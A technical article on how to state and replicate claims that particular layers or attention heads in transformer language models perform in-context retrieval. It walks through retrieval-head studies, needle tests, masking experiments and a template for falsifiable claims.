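# Replication standards for claims about where transformer models retrieve information

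## What it means to say that retrieval happens at a place in a model

A language model is a program that takes a text and computes how likely each entry in a fixed vocabulary is to come next. Most large language models today are transformers, neural networks that pass the text through a stack of layers with the same design. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out which computations inside such a network produce its behaviour. Papers in this field often make localisation claims, which are claims that a particular part of a model does a particular job.

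A user puts a passphrase near the start of a long document and asks for it at the end, and the model answers correctly. A paper then reports that the late layers retrieved the passphrase, or that a small set of components did, the "retrieval heads" that Wu and colleagues described in 2025. Anyone replicating such a finding has to know what it claims about the inside of the network, and understanding that requires some technical background.

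### One prompt on its way through a transformer

A prompt might open with "The secret passphrase is K7Q2M", continue with several thousand words of unrelated text and end with "What is the secret passphrase?" A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. It will probably split an unusual string like K7Q2M into several tokens, perhaps K, 7, Q, 2 and M. The model then looks up a vector for each token, which is a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and can be tens of thousands long in large ones. Each token position then has its own vector, which the layers update one after another.

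Interpretability researchers call that running vector the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and each layer reads from it and adds a result back. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer $l$ in two steps (leaving out normalisation):

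$$x^{l,\text{mid}} = x^{l} + \text{attn}^{l}(x^{l}), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{l,\text{mid}} + \text{mlp}^{l}(x^{l,\text{mid}})$$

Each transformer layer has an attention block followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block, also called a feed-forward network. The attention block consists of several attention heads working in parallel. The MLP block processes each position separately, so only the attention heads move information from one position to another.

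In the passphrase example, the residual stream at the final question mark starts out with little more than the vector for a question mark. The information that identifies K as the next token has to reach that position through attention heads, because MLP blocks can only transform what is already there. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry. It then converts the logits into probabilities. If retrieval worked, K has the highest probability. The model appends K to the text and runs again to get the 7.

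Zhang and colleagues point out that an analyst can split the final prediction into contributions from individual parts because every block adds its output to the same stream. Localisation would be a much less natural idea without this property. But the parts are not independent. Information stays in the stream until a later layer removes it, so the layer that uses a piece of information can be far from the layer that wrote it.

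### Reading and writing inside a head

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a head as reading from the residual streams at the current and earlier positions and writing to the current one. Elhage and colleagues break this into three steps. The head computes a value vector for every source token, $v_j = W_V x_j$. It takes a sum of these vectors weighted by attention, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. Then it multiplies the sum by an output matrix and adds the result, $W_O r_i$, to the stream at position $i$.

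The head calculates the attention weights $A_{ij}$ separately. It computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at each source position, takes the product of the query with each key, and uses the softmax function to turn the products into positive weights that sum to one. This QK (query-key) part of the head determines where the head attends. The OV (output-value) part, made up of $W_V$ and $W_O$, determines what the head then adds to the stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two parts are separable. One could record a model's attention weights in a first run, hold them fixed in a second, and study the OV parts on their own.

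For a head to fetch the passphrase directly, its QK part must put attention weight on the K near the start of the document, and its OV part must turn the information at that position into an update that raises the logit of K.

A head's attention pattern is much easier to inspect than the vectors that pass through its OV part. The pattern is a grid of weights that anyone can plot. The coordinates of the vectors need not correspond to anything a person could name, and *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) calls the OV part "the opaque half". Seeing a head attend to the passphrase is therefore not enough to conclude that the head retrieved it.

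Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, give an illustration of how this goes wrong. Two heads attend to the words "Eiffel Tower" in a passage, and the correct answer to the question is "Yuki". The first head gives the words an attention weight of 0.30, but what it writes has no component in the direction of "Yuki", so it contributes about zero to that logit. The second head gives them a weight of only 0.08 and contributes 1.3. The quantity behind these figures multiplies reading by writing:

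$$\phi = u_y^{\top}\,(\alpha\, W_O v)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the attention weight, $v$ is the value vector at the source token, and $u_y$ is the unembedding vector of the answer. An analyst who ranks heads by attention picks the first head, even though it passed on no useful information.

Attention weights are less likely to mislead in the case of K7Q2M, because this is literal retrieval: the answer's own characters are in the prompt, so a head that attends to them will usually also write them. In non-literal retrieval, the model has to infer the answer from a passage that need not contain it, so the content a head writes can differ from the text it attends to. Attention weights have another defect, even in literal retrieval. *The Atlas of In-Context Learning* (Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues, 2025) notes that many heads concentrate attention on the first token of a text, whatever it is,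 which obscures the weights on the other tokens.

### From the prompt or from the weights

A model can get K7Q2M only from the prompt. Finding it there and using it in the output is in-context retrieval. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example of factual recall, in which a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The prompt does not mention Rome, so the model must produce it from its weights, the numbers set during training.

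A correct answer does not always show whether the model retrieved it from the context or from its weights. Kahardipraja and colleagues show a model a false passage in which Mike Tyson was a New York firefighter from 1980 to 1984, then ask what he has worked as. The model can get "firefighter" only from the passage and "boxer" only from its weights. If the passage had been true, both sources would have given the same answer. This is why experimenters like to use invented passphrases and false biographies.

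The same study looked for separate heads behind the two routes in three models (Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2). It then used ablation, which sets a component's contribution to zero or to an average, to see what the model loses. In Llama 3.1, removing the heads linked to stored knowledge did little harm to answers based on a passage. However, removing the heads linked to the prompt also hurt answers to questions without any passage, probably, in Kahardipraja and colleagues' view, because those heads also process the question itself. The two kinds of retrieval therefore draw on clearly different sources of information, but the parts of the model they use are less clearly separate.

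Not all papers distinguish retrieval from factual recall. *Look Before You Leap* (Variengien and Winsor, 2023) assembles 15 "retrieval tasks", which include questions about a story but also "On which continent did Muhammad Ali live?", a question that tests factual recall.

### What "where" can refer to

Sometimes the place is a layer. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) looks for "retrieval layers" by setting the query and key matrices of one attention layer at a time to zero and measuring how far accuracy falls on several retrieval benchmarks. With both matrices at zero (and no bias terms), all the query-key products are equal, so the layer spreads its attention evenly over the text, while its value and output matrices stay the same. A retrieval layer in this sense is a layer whose attention pattern matters for the task, which is narrower than the name suggests.

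More often the place is a set of heads. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) identifies 87 retrieval heads in the model OLMo-2. Masking all of them reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00 on a needle test, in which the model must retrieve a short fact hidden in a long irrelevant text. Masking 87 other heads chosen at random did not change accuracy. This is strong evidence about the 87 heads as a group, at contexts of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, but it does not show that any single head is indispensable, or even that each one contributes. Gema and colleagues make the same point about the heads they identify, which they ask readers to interpret as a circuit that works collectively.

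A single head has an address such as "layer 17, head 5", but the head number means nothing outside that model. Trott (2025) explains in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. There is no reason to expect two models with the same architecture and training data to develop the same function at the same head number. Layers do have an order, so claims about several models tend to use depth, which can be absolute or relative. Layer 16 is halfway up a model with 32 layers and a quarter of the way up one with 64. "Layer 16" and "the middle of the model" are therefore different predictions about the 64-layer model, and at most one of them can be right if the function sits in a single layer.

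Retrieval may not happen in any single band of layers. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) studied induction heads, which continue a pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what followed it. Ablating these heads in only the upper or only the lower half of the layers weakened the models' tendency to recall items in order. Ablating an equal number across all layers weakened it more, in models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. Heads in both halves contribute, so a claim that named only one half would leave out part of the mechanism.

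Fully locating a head's output requires naming the layer, the head and the token position. Each layer computes something at every position in the text, so "the late layers retrieve the passphrase" doesn't specify whether retrieval happens at the passphrase, at the question or at the last token before the answer.

### One retrieval, several places

Even the simplest copying takes more than one step. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, because an induction head depends on an earlier head that marks each position with the token before it. In the passphrase example, such a pair of heads could supply the 7 once the model has written K, because the 7 in the document is marked as preceded by K. The pair could not supply the K in the same way, because the answer does not yet contain a K to match, so the first character of an answer may well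 depend on different heads from the rest.

Variengien and Winsor found a division of labour on a larger scale. They used activation patching, which replaces an internal activation in one run with the activation from another run to see how the output changes. (Heimersheim and Nanda contrast this with ablation, while *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats it as one kind of ablation, so readers have to check which usage a paper follows.) In one run, the prompt asked for the city in a story. They took the residual stream at the last token in a middle layer from that run and inserted it into a run on a different story, about Bob in Paris. The model answered "Paris". If the middle layer had already held the answer, the model would have named the first story's city. The layer instead held the request, and later layers applied it to whichever story was in the prompt.

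Variengien and Winsor tested this on 18 models with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. When they forced the division on the model, the correct answer kept more than 70% of its original probability in 98 of 106 combinations of model and task. But the experiment covers only the last token position, so it does not show whether any preparation happens at the position of the fact.

Later work supports the same conclusion. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) used prompts with several groups of entities and patched the last token position layer by layer. In some layers, that position holds information about which entities belong together, and in later layers it holds the answer. Transferring the answer becomes the most common effect of patching within one or two layers of the last layer where patching does not transfer it. Kahardipraja and colleagues instead traced output scores back through the network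 and found that the influence of the question's tokens peaks in the middle layers, while that of the answer's tokens peaks deeper. The studies agree on the order of the stages. If one paper locates "retrieval" in the middle layers and another locates it in the late layers, both may therefore be correctly describing different stages.

### Who relies on the answer, and how to check it again

Researchers use localisation claims to explain behaviour, such as why a model ignores a document in its context. Engineers can use them to save memory. While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so memory use grows with the length of the text. If only some heads retrieve information from distant tokens, an engineer can keep the full store for those heads and trim it for the others. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* uses localisation to repair long-range recall damaged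 by fine-tuning. It ranks attention layers by their measured importance for retrieval and restores the weights of the top quarter.

Auditors want to know where an answer came from. Kahardipraja and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the outputs of their retrieval heads to tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from the weights. It scored at least 94% on a measure where guessing gives 50%, and the heads' attention pointed to the right source token in at least 84% of cases. A tool built on misidentified heads could point an auditor to the wrong passage.

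Researchers can recheck a claim in three ways, and the definitions in the National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) apply well. A reproduction reruns the same analysis with the same data and code. In the passphrase example, that means using the same prompts and model weights, which should return the same heads. A replication collects new data on the same question, with the original methods or different ones. It might use new passphrases in new documents or another way of detecting the heads. A generalisation test takes the claim outside its original scope, perhaps to another model family or to questions that require inference.

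Usage of these terms varies. In 2016 the Association for Computing Machinery, the main society for computer scientists, adopted definitions that nearly swap the first two. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), which uses AI agents to check interpretability studies, applies "replication quality" to a test of whether a fresh session of the same AI model can obtain the reported results again without seeing the report. The National Academies would probably call that reproducibility.

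Whether an experiment is a replication or a generalisation test also depends on how the claim is worded. An experiment on a Qwen model cannot refute the claim that 87 particular heads in OLMo-2 retrieve the needle, because that claim covers only OLMo-2. A negative result on the Qwen model would, however, count against the broader claim that transformer language models retrieve in their late layers.

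## Stating the claim so that a replication can refute it

To replicate a localisation claim, a researcher first needs a version of it that some result could contradict. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) see the lack of such versions as the field's main weakness. They ask researchers to state concretely what to expect if a hypothesis is false (the null outcome) and if it is true (the alternative). The paper that introduced retrieval heads is a useful example because its experiments are broad, but its conclusions go beyond them.

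### How the search for retrieval heads worked

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (ICLR 2025), Wu, Wang and colleagues looked for attention heads that copy text from the prompt into the answer. Their first version, from 2024, differs in a few places that matter to a replicator.

The study covered eleven models from the Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families. Four were base models, which had gone through pretraining only. Most of the others were derivatives trained further on longer texts or tuned for chat. One, Mixtral-8x7B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parallel MLP blocks. Wu and colleagues presume that its developer built it from a smaller Mistral model.

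Wu and colleagues used needle tests for all their detection work. They had three sets of samples, each with its own question, needle and surrounding text. One needle was a sentence about San Francisco, which named eating a sandwich in Dolores Park as the city's best activity. They ran each set at 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens and put the needle at 10 different depths, which makes about 600 tests per model. They also checked by hand that the models could not answer the questions from their weights.

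A head counts as copying a token if, when the model generates that token, the head's highest attention weight is on the same token in the needle. The head's score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies, averaged over the tests, and a head that scores above 0.1 is called a retrieval head. Wu and colleagues describe this threshold both as copying in at least 10% of tests and as retrieving at least 10% of the tokens. These are different properties, but a head that copies the whole needle in one test out of ten gets the same score, 0.1, as a head that copies a tenth of the needle in every test.

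### The five claims

Wu and colleagues conclude that retrieval heads are universal, sparse, intrinsic, dynamically activated and causal.

"Universal" means that every model they examined had some of these heads. "Sparse" means that each model had few. Across the models, 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, 0.1% to 0.8% scored above 0.5, and 45% to 73% scored exactly zero.

"Intrinsic" means that the heads are already present in the base model and that its derivatives keep using them. Scores correlated at 0.84 between Llama-2-7B and its long-context derivative, 0.87 between Qwen1.5-14B and its chat version, and 0.91 between Mistral-7B and Mixtral. Correlations between families were all below 0.05. Yi was not part of this comparison.

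"Dynamically activated" refers to how strong and weak heads differ. Twelve heads in Llama-2-7B-80K and 36 in Yi-6B-200K copied at least one needle token in every context, while weaker heads activated only for certain tokens or contexts.

The causal claim rests on masking heads, a form of ablation. Masking the 20 highest-scoring heads of Llama-2-7B-80K reduced the needle score to 63.6 out of 100, compared with 94.7 when 20 random heads were masked. Wu and colleagues masked up to 100 heads in three models (Llama-2-7B-80K, Mixtral and Yi-6B-200K), and the scores fell below 50 once they had masked about 50 heads, or 5% of the total. The models at first left out parts of the needle, such as the sandwich. As more heads were masked, they increasingly made up answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge.

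As supporting evidence, Wu and colleagues report that retrieval heads are active when the model finds the needle and partly or wholly inactive when it hallucinates. This result could hardly have turned out otherwise, because their measure counts a head as active only if the model writes a token from the needle. If the model writes about the Golden Gate Bridge instead, no head can count as active. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) repeats Leavitt and Morcos's warning about explanations that merely redescribe behaviour, and this result comes close to being such an explanation. Wu and colleagues' observation that the strongest retrieval heads attended mainly to the first tokens of the prompt during hallucinations is better evidence, because those heads could have attended to the needle and failed to pass it on.

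### Why one claim has to become several

Wu and colleagues summarize their findings by calling retrieval heads "largely responsible" for retrieving information. No single experiment could refute that claim, because it combines several statements that can be true or false independently.

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) removed a small set of heads from a Qwen model doing arithmetic with clock times. This damaged the model's answers, and restoring the leading head's normal activity on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. These results show that the head matters to the task, but not that it specifies which operation to perform. Quirke then moved the head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. This made the addition prompt's answer more likely, but a control activation from another subtraction prompt did so even more, so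 the head carried general content from the prompt rather than the operation.

For retrieval heads, it helps to separate existence, number, location, necessity, specificity and scope.

### Existence and number

The existence statement is that every transformer language model that passes the needle test has at least one head with a score above 0.1. The evidence for it comes from the eleven models. A model that passes the test but has no such head would refute it. The statement must be limited to models that pass, because otherwise any model too weak to find the needle would look like a counterexample.

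The statement has held up so far. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, ran the original detection script on newer Llama, Qwen and Olmo models and found a small group of high-scoring heads in each. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* found retrieval heads in all four of its models with a simpler detector. But the statement is easy to satisfy, because one head among a thousand is enough.

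Claims about number are much more fragile. Wu and colleagues put the share of retrieval heads at less than 5% in their abstract but at 3% to 6% in their results. A new model with 5.5% would contradict the abstract but agree with the results.

The number of retrieval heads also depends on the score threshold. The paper's code repository, *Retrieval Head* (nightdessert, 2024), lists the ten best heads of Llama-2-7B-80K with their scores. Six score above 0.5, which is 0.6% of the model's 1,024 heads. This helps explain an inconsistent caption in the paper, which puts the share above 0.5 at under 1% for all models but at 3.2% for this one. The 3.2% is probably the share above 0.1, in which case the model would have about 33 retrieval heads at that threshold instead of six.

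Later studies drew it in different places. Ma and Okazaki used 0.1 for Llama-3.1, which gave 40 heads, and 0.05 for Qwen3, which gave 79. They had tried both values on each model and kept the one that worked better for their training method, so the two counts do not show that Qwen3 has twice as many retrieval heads. Even with a fixed threshold, the number in OLMo-2 varied between 81 and 95 across the sets of context lengths in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*

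Taking a fixed number of top-ranked heads still leaves the cut-off arbitrary. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) compares the heads active at each generation step with fixed lists of the top 20, 50 and 100, so that the comparison does not rest on a single cut-off. In Llama-3.1-8B, only a few heads were active at any one step. When the method had to use 10 or 20 heads per step, it included some that were not retrieving, and accuracy fell.

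A testable version of the claim would be that 3% to 6% of heads score above 0.1 on needle tests of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. A share outside that range, measured with the same detector and lengths, would refute the claim for the model tested. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* reports 8.5% for OLMo-2, but with a different detector and contexts of at most 8,192 tokens. That result does not yet refute the claim, but it is a reason to run the original test on OLMo-2.

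### Location

The claim "all models have retrieval heads" would be true however those heads were arranged, even if one model had all of them in its second layer and another had all of them in its last.

Wu and colleagues map the scores by layer and head, but none of their five claims is about depth, although the data would allow one. In the repository's list for Llama-2-7B-80K, the ten best heads are in layers 6 to 21 of 32. Four of them are in layers 6 to 8, and none is in the last ten layers. For Yi-6B-200K, the paper labels nine of the strongest heads, which are in layers 11 to 23. These lists give little support to the idea that retrieval heads are concentrated in the late layers, but they are very short and cover only two models.

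The low correlations between families don't show whether their retrieval heads are at different depths, because the correlations match heads by index number, which is arbitrary. Two families could have their retrieval heads at the same depths and still show a correlation near zero.

A replicator who wants to test a claim about depth has to state it in numbers. For illustration, the claim might be that at least 80% of the heads with a retrieval score above 0.1 lie between 20% and 70% of the way through the model. A model with half of its retrieval heads outside that range would refute the claim.

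The intrinsic claim includes a narrower claim that a derivative model keeps its retrieval heads at the same addresses as its base model. Wu and colleagues report correlations for three such pairs, and a derivative whose scores correlate weakly with its base model's would be a counterexample. A replicator has to choose a coefficient before testing this, because the 2025 paper calls the correlations Spearman in one sentence and Pearson in the next. Spearman's coefficient compares ranks and Pearson's compares scores, so the two can differ substantially when half or more of the heads are tied at zero.

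### Necessity

The necessity statement is that a model fails the needle test when its retrieval heads are masked but passes when the same number of other heads are masked. The published masking curve covers three models, and an appendix adds Jamba, which combines attention with another kind of layer. Three details of the wording affect what would count as a refutation.

The claim should specify which heads the experimenter masks. If Llama-2-7B-80K has about 33 heads with a retrieval score above 0.1, then masking the top 50 removes all of its retrieval heads and about 17 others that don't meet the definition. The drop in test performance to below 50 is therefore evidence about the top 5% of heads, a somewhat larger set than the one the paper calls retrieval heads.

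The claim should also give a number for the effect of the control condition. The abstract says that removing random heads does not affect retrieval, but the results section says only that the effect is "much smaller". If random masking lowered retrieval scores by five points in a replication, that would contradict the abstract but be consistent with the results section.

The most important thing to specify is how far accuracy should drop when the heads are masked. When *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* masked the 58 retrieval heads it had found in Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 1.00 to 0.58, while masking 58 random heads changed nothing. The replication failed if the prediction was that accuracy would fall below 0.5, but clearly succeeded if the prediction was only that it would fall more than under random masking. Anyone who picks between these predictions after seeing the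 result can therefore choose the verdict. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends setting numerical thresholds before the analysis so that nobody can quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one that passes.

Masking also doesn't test whether the heads are sufficient for retrieval. Wu and colleagues did not check whether restoring the heads in a damaged model brings retrieval back, so "responsible for" is a stronger claim than their results support.

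### Specificity

The needle score would also fall if masking retrieval heads simply broke the model, so the specificity statement is that abilities which do not depend on the prompt survive the masking. All the benchmark results on this point come from one model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, with 50 or 100 heads masked.

| Task | No masking | 50 / 100 retrieval heads masked | 50 / 100 random heads masked |
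|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about recent news articles (F1) | 55.7 | 47.5 / 32.3 | 56.7 / 55.4 |
| MMLU, answer only (accuracy) | 57.0 | 57.2 / 54.0 | 55.6 / 54.2 |
| GSM8K, answer only (accuracy) | 2.5 | 1.8 / 2.3 | 2.8 / 2.3 |
| GSM8K, with written reasoning (accuracy) | 45.1 | 22.1 / 2.0 | 34.4 / 21.3 |

The results on the news questions fit the claim, since the answers are in the articles. The best evidence for specificity comes from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where masking retrieval heads did about as little harm as masking random heads. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is less informative. Without written reasoning, the model solved only 2.5% of the problems, so its score had almost no room to fall.

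When the model reasoned in writing, masking 100 retrieval heads nearly wiped out its score, but masking 100 random heads also cut the score by more than half. Wu and colleagues attribute the larger loss to retrieval, because the model has to keep referring back to the question and to its own earlier steps. Their examples fit this explanation, since the model with masked retrieval heads made up prices instead of using those stated in the question. But general damage to the model could account for part of the loss. Ma and Okazaki found that Llama-3.1's score on another mathematics test fell below 0.1 once they masked more than 60 heads, and they warn that masking too many makes a model produce incoherent repetitions. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that process both images and text. Masking the top 1% of heads left much of the retrieval ability intact,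 while masking the top 10% produced many more repetitive outputs.

If masking the retrieval heads caused a large drop in performance on a task that needs no lookup, that would refute the claim that the heads are specific to retrieval, provided that the model did well on the task before masking and that masking random heads did not cause the same drop.

### Scope

Wu and colleagues describe the heads as retrieving information by "either copy-paste or paraphrase", but their detector scores only copying, so it misses the non-literal retrieval heads that Gema and colleagues study. The evidence on paraphrase is a few sample outputs in the appendix, in which a model with 100 retrieval heads masked garbles descriptions of invented places. These samples are suggestive, but they don't give a success rate that a replication could compare with its own.

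The statements also differ in which models they cover. Existence was tested on eleven models, the masking curve on three and the comparison of tasks on one. A replication on a twelfth model would therefore be a routine check of existence but only the second test of specificity. Trott hopes for a typology that would predict which models share a mechanism, but until there is one, a claim has to list the models it covers.

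### A template for the claim

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) proposes that all laboratories express their claims in the same basic terms: components, the connections between them, interventions, and measured outcomes. Six fields are enough for a claim about retrieval heads, and they are listed below for the necessity statement.

| Field | Entry for retrieval heads |
|---|---|
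| Unit | The 5% of attention heads with the highest copy scores, averaged over about 600 needle tests |
| Function | Copying the needle's tokens from the prompt into the answer |
| Task population | Needle tests with new needles and new surrounding text, 1,000 to 50,000 tokens long, whose answers the model cannot know from its weights |
| Model population | Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 models that score at least 90 out of 100 without masking |
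| Predicted effect | The score falls below 50 when the unit is masked, and by no more than 10 points when the same number of random heads outside the unit is masked |
| Refuting result | In any of these models, the score stays at 50 or above with the unit masked, or random masking costs more than 10 points |

Wu and colleagues supply most of these entries. They set no minimum score for a model and no limit on the effect of random masking, so the 90 and the 10 are illustrative, and a replicator should choose both values before running anything. The unit is a percentage because 50 heads would be a much smaller share of a 34-billion-parameter model than of a 7-billion-parameter one. The model population is wider than the evidence, since the masking curve includes no Qwen model. Qwen1.5-14B would be a sensible first test, because a failure there would refute the claim as the table states it without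 contradicting any masking result they reported.

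## Choosing the tasks on which retrieval is tested

The task population entered in that template affects the result because a detection method scores heads on what they do with particular prompts. If every prompt asks for a code, the method finds heads that fetch codes, and only further experiments can show whether those heads also fetch names, translated sentences or objects in a picture.

### The needle test and NoLiMa

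A needle test item from *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* contains the sentence "The magic word is", followed by a random identifier, within a long text and ends with the question "What is the magic word?" The question and the needle share the words "magic word", so the model can find the needle by matching words and then only has to copy the identifier.

Like the passphrase K7Q2M, the random identifier prevents the model from answering from memory. The needle test was published in 2023, and most of the models in the study are newer, so its original needle, about the sandwich in Dolores Park, may be in their training data. A replicator who keeps that needle has to repeat Wu and colleagues' manual check for every new model, which a fresh random string makes unnecessary. The model also has to look up every piece of an identifier, while it can predict parts of a sentence about San Francisco from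 grammar and the words it has already written.

When a test question shares its wording with the passage that answers it, success shows that the model can find and copy a string over a long distance, but not that it can find a passage worded differently from the question.

*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark in which a model can't find the needle by matching its words to those of the question. In one item, the needle states that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. The benchmark has 58 question-needle pairs, and each needle is placed at 26 positions in each of 5 long texts, which makes 7,540 tests at each text length.

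In the NoLiMa example, the question and the needle have no literal match, so the model must connect Dresden with the opera house, but it can still copy the answer, "Yuki", from the needle. A detector that looks for copying can therefore run on NoLiMa, but it will identify the heads that copy the name and miss any non-literal retrieval head that makes the connection.

NoLiMa also mixes in-context retrieval with factual recall. If a model fails the Dresden question after an ablation, it may have lost the ability to find Yuki or the knowledge of where the opera house is. Two extra questions help separate these. One asks where the Semper Opera House is, without any long text, and the other keeps the text and asks who lives next to the Semper Opera House. If the model can still answer both, the ablation has probably damaged the step that connects the two facts.

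Low scores are a practical problem because they leave little for an ablation to reduce. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that an unmodified Qwen2.5-7B scores 36.7% on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens and 17.2% at 32,000. Qwen3-4B falls from 30.6% to 4.0%, which is about as little room for a further drop as there was on GSM8K without written reasoning. Experiments on small models therefore need short texts or the easiest items.

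### The surrounding text, the number of facts and the samples

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) raises three objections to needle tests: a single inserted sentence is a very narrow kind of evidence, it is easier to find because it is unrelated to the surrounding text, and the task is too artificial to stand in for real ones. The second objection matters most for localisation, because a head that reacts to any out-of-place sentence could look like a retrieval head when the test contains only one. Inserting a second sentence of the same form, with a different code for a different question, would distinguish such a head from a retrieval head.

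Retrieval is harder when the surrounding text is related to the question. *UNREAL* (2026) added irrelevant passages to NoLiMa prompts and found that passages a retrieval system had picked for the question lowered scores more than the same number of random ones, and that the gap grew as more passages were added. Natural documents contain many passages that are related to the question but don't answer it. However, they give the experimenter less control, because the model may already know the answer and the exact tokens it needs are harder to mark.

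Changing a prompt's length while keeping the needle at the same relative depth also changes the needle's distance from the question. A needle halfway through the prompt is about 2,000 tokens from the question in a 4,000-token prompt and about 16,000 in a 32,000-token prompt. A replication should therefore record both length and distance. Token counts also differ between models because their tokenizers split text differently. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) avoids this difference by setting lengths in characters, from 10,000 to 1 million, so that every model receives the same text.

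The same study adapts NoLiMa to more than one fact by adding a second needle that either agrees or conflicts with general knowledge. It also requires the model to cite its evidence, which helps show whether a model that answered correctly used the passage.

When a task involves several facts, the experimenter must also decide which tokens a head has to attend to. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024) used a task in which the model reads ten documents and gives the numbers of the two that support a statement. They scored each head once for attending to the document number and once for attending to the supporting text. The cosine similarity between the two lists of scores, which would be 1 if they were proportional and 0 if no head scored on both, was 0.08 in Llama-3 and 0.07 in Mistral. The heads identified as "retrieval heads" on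 this one task were therefore almost entirely different depending on which tokens counted. The two scoring formulas differ slightly, but that is unlikely to explain such low similarity.

The last choice is whether to ablate heads on the same samples used to detect them. Some heads score well on those samples partly by chance, so reusing the samples will exaggerate the heads' importance. In *From Retrieval to Recognition*, Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied models that transcribe text, tables and formulas from images, with 400 samples for each. They searched for heads separately in two groups of 160 and kept the remaining 80 for ablation. At least 19 of the top 20 heads were the same in both searches every time.

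The number of prompts can overstate how varied the samples are. Wu and colleagues' 600 tests contain only three needles, repeated at different lengths and depths. A replicator who detects heads at one set of depths and tests them at another is still using the same needles. Huangfu and colleagues kept a separate needle for their ablation test, which is a better safeguard than changing the depths.

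### How far the heads change with the task

Zhao and colleagues give the most direct comparison between text tasks. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to read 32,000 tokens, changing only the attention heads. The training tasks were questions with one relevant paragraph, questions that need three linked facts, and the citation task. Each task used real examples and several kinds of synthetic ones, the simplest of which were lists of invented dictionary entries.

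Training on synthetic data mostly changed how many heads took part in retrieval. On the three-fact questions, the Llama-3 model trained on real data had 129 heads with a score above zero. The model trained on a natural-sounding synthetic version had 112, of which about 76% were also among the 129. The model trained on the dictionary version had 74, of which about 82% were among the 129. The overlap expected by chance is about 13%. Both models trained on synthetic data answered fewer questions correctly than the one trained on real data.

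Head scores differed more between tasks than between the two kinds of question. The similarity of the scores was 0.84 in Llama-3 and 0.87 in Mistral between the two kinds of question, 0.44 to 0.74 between the questions and the citation of document numbers, and 0.15 to 0.28 between the questions and the supporting-text task. Zhao and colleagues suggest that different tasks use different subsets of retrieval heads. However, each list of scores came from a model trained on that task, so the weights changed along with the task.

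*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the QRHead method, cites this work as showing that copy-based heads generalise poorly across domains. That is a strong reading, because the similarity between the two kinds of question is high, and comparing scores does not show how removing the heads found on one task affects performance on another.

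**Generation step.** The active heads also change within a single answer. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* applied the copying rule to one generated token at a time in five models. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads copied at each step, but 238 of the 1,024 heads copied at least once. The sets of copying heads for two consecutive tokens had a Jaccard overlap of only 0.28 (the number of heads in both sets divided by the number of distinct heads in either). The heads also changed from step to step on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. There, the study scored heads by their attention to the supporting facts instead of by copying.

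Masking the heads active at each step made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Masking the same number of heads from the top of a fixed list reduced performance much less. The comparison favours step-by-step masking, though, because a trial run has already identified the heads that copy the next token, and the masking removes exactly those.

**Prompt style.** An experimenter can describe a task in words or show solved examples, such as "Korea: Seoul; Japan:". In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two styles in 13 models on 17 simple tasks. They looked for attention heads whose output, translated into vocabulary entries, names the task, such as "cities" when the prompt asks for a capital. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on average, 73% of these heads appeared under both styles.

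Yang and colleagues report that their "retrieval heads" also recur across prompt styles. But they use the term for heads that produce "Tokyo" when the prompt mentions Japan but not Tokyo, which is factual recall. Their result therefore does not show that heads which copy from the prompt recur across styles. This could easily be tested by asking for the same hidden code once with an instruction and once with solved examples.

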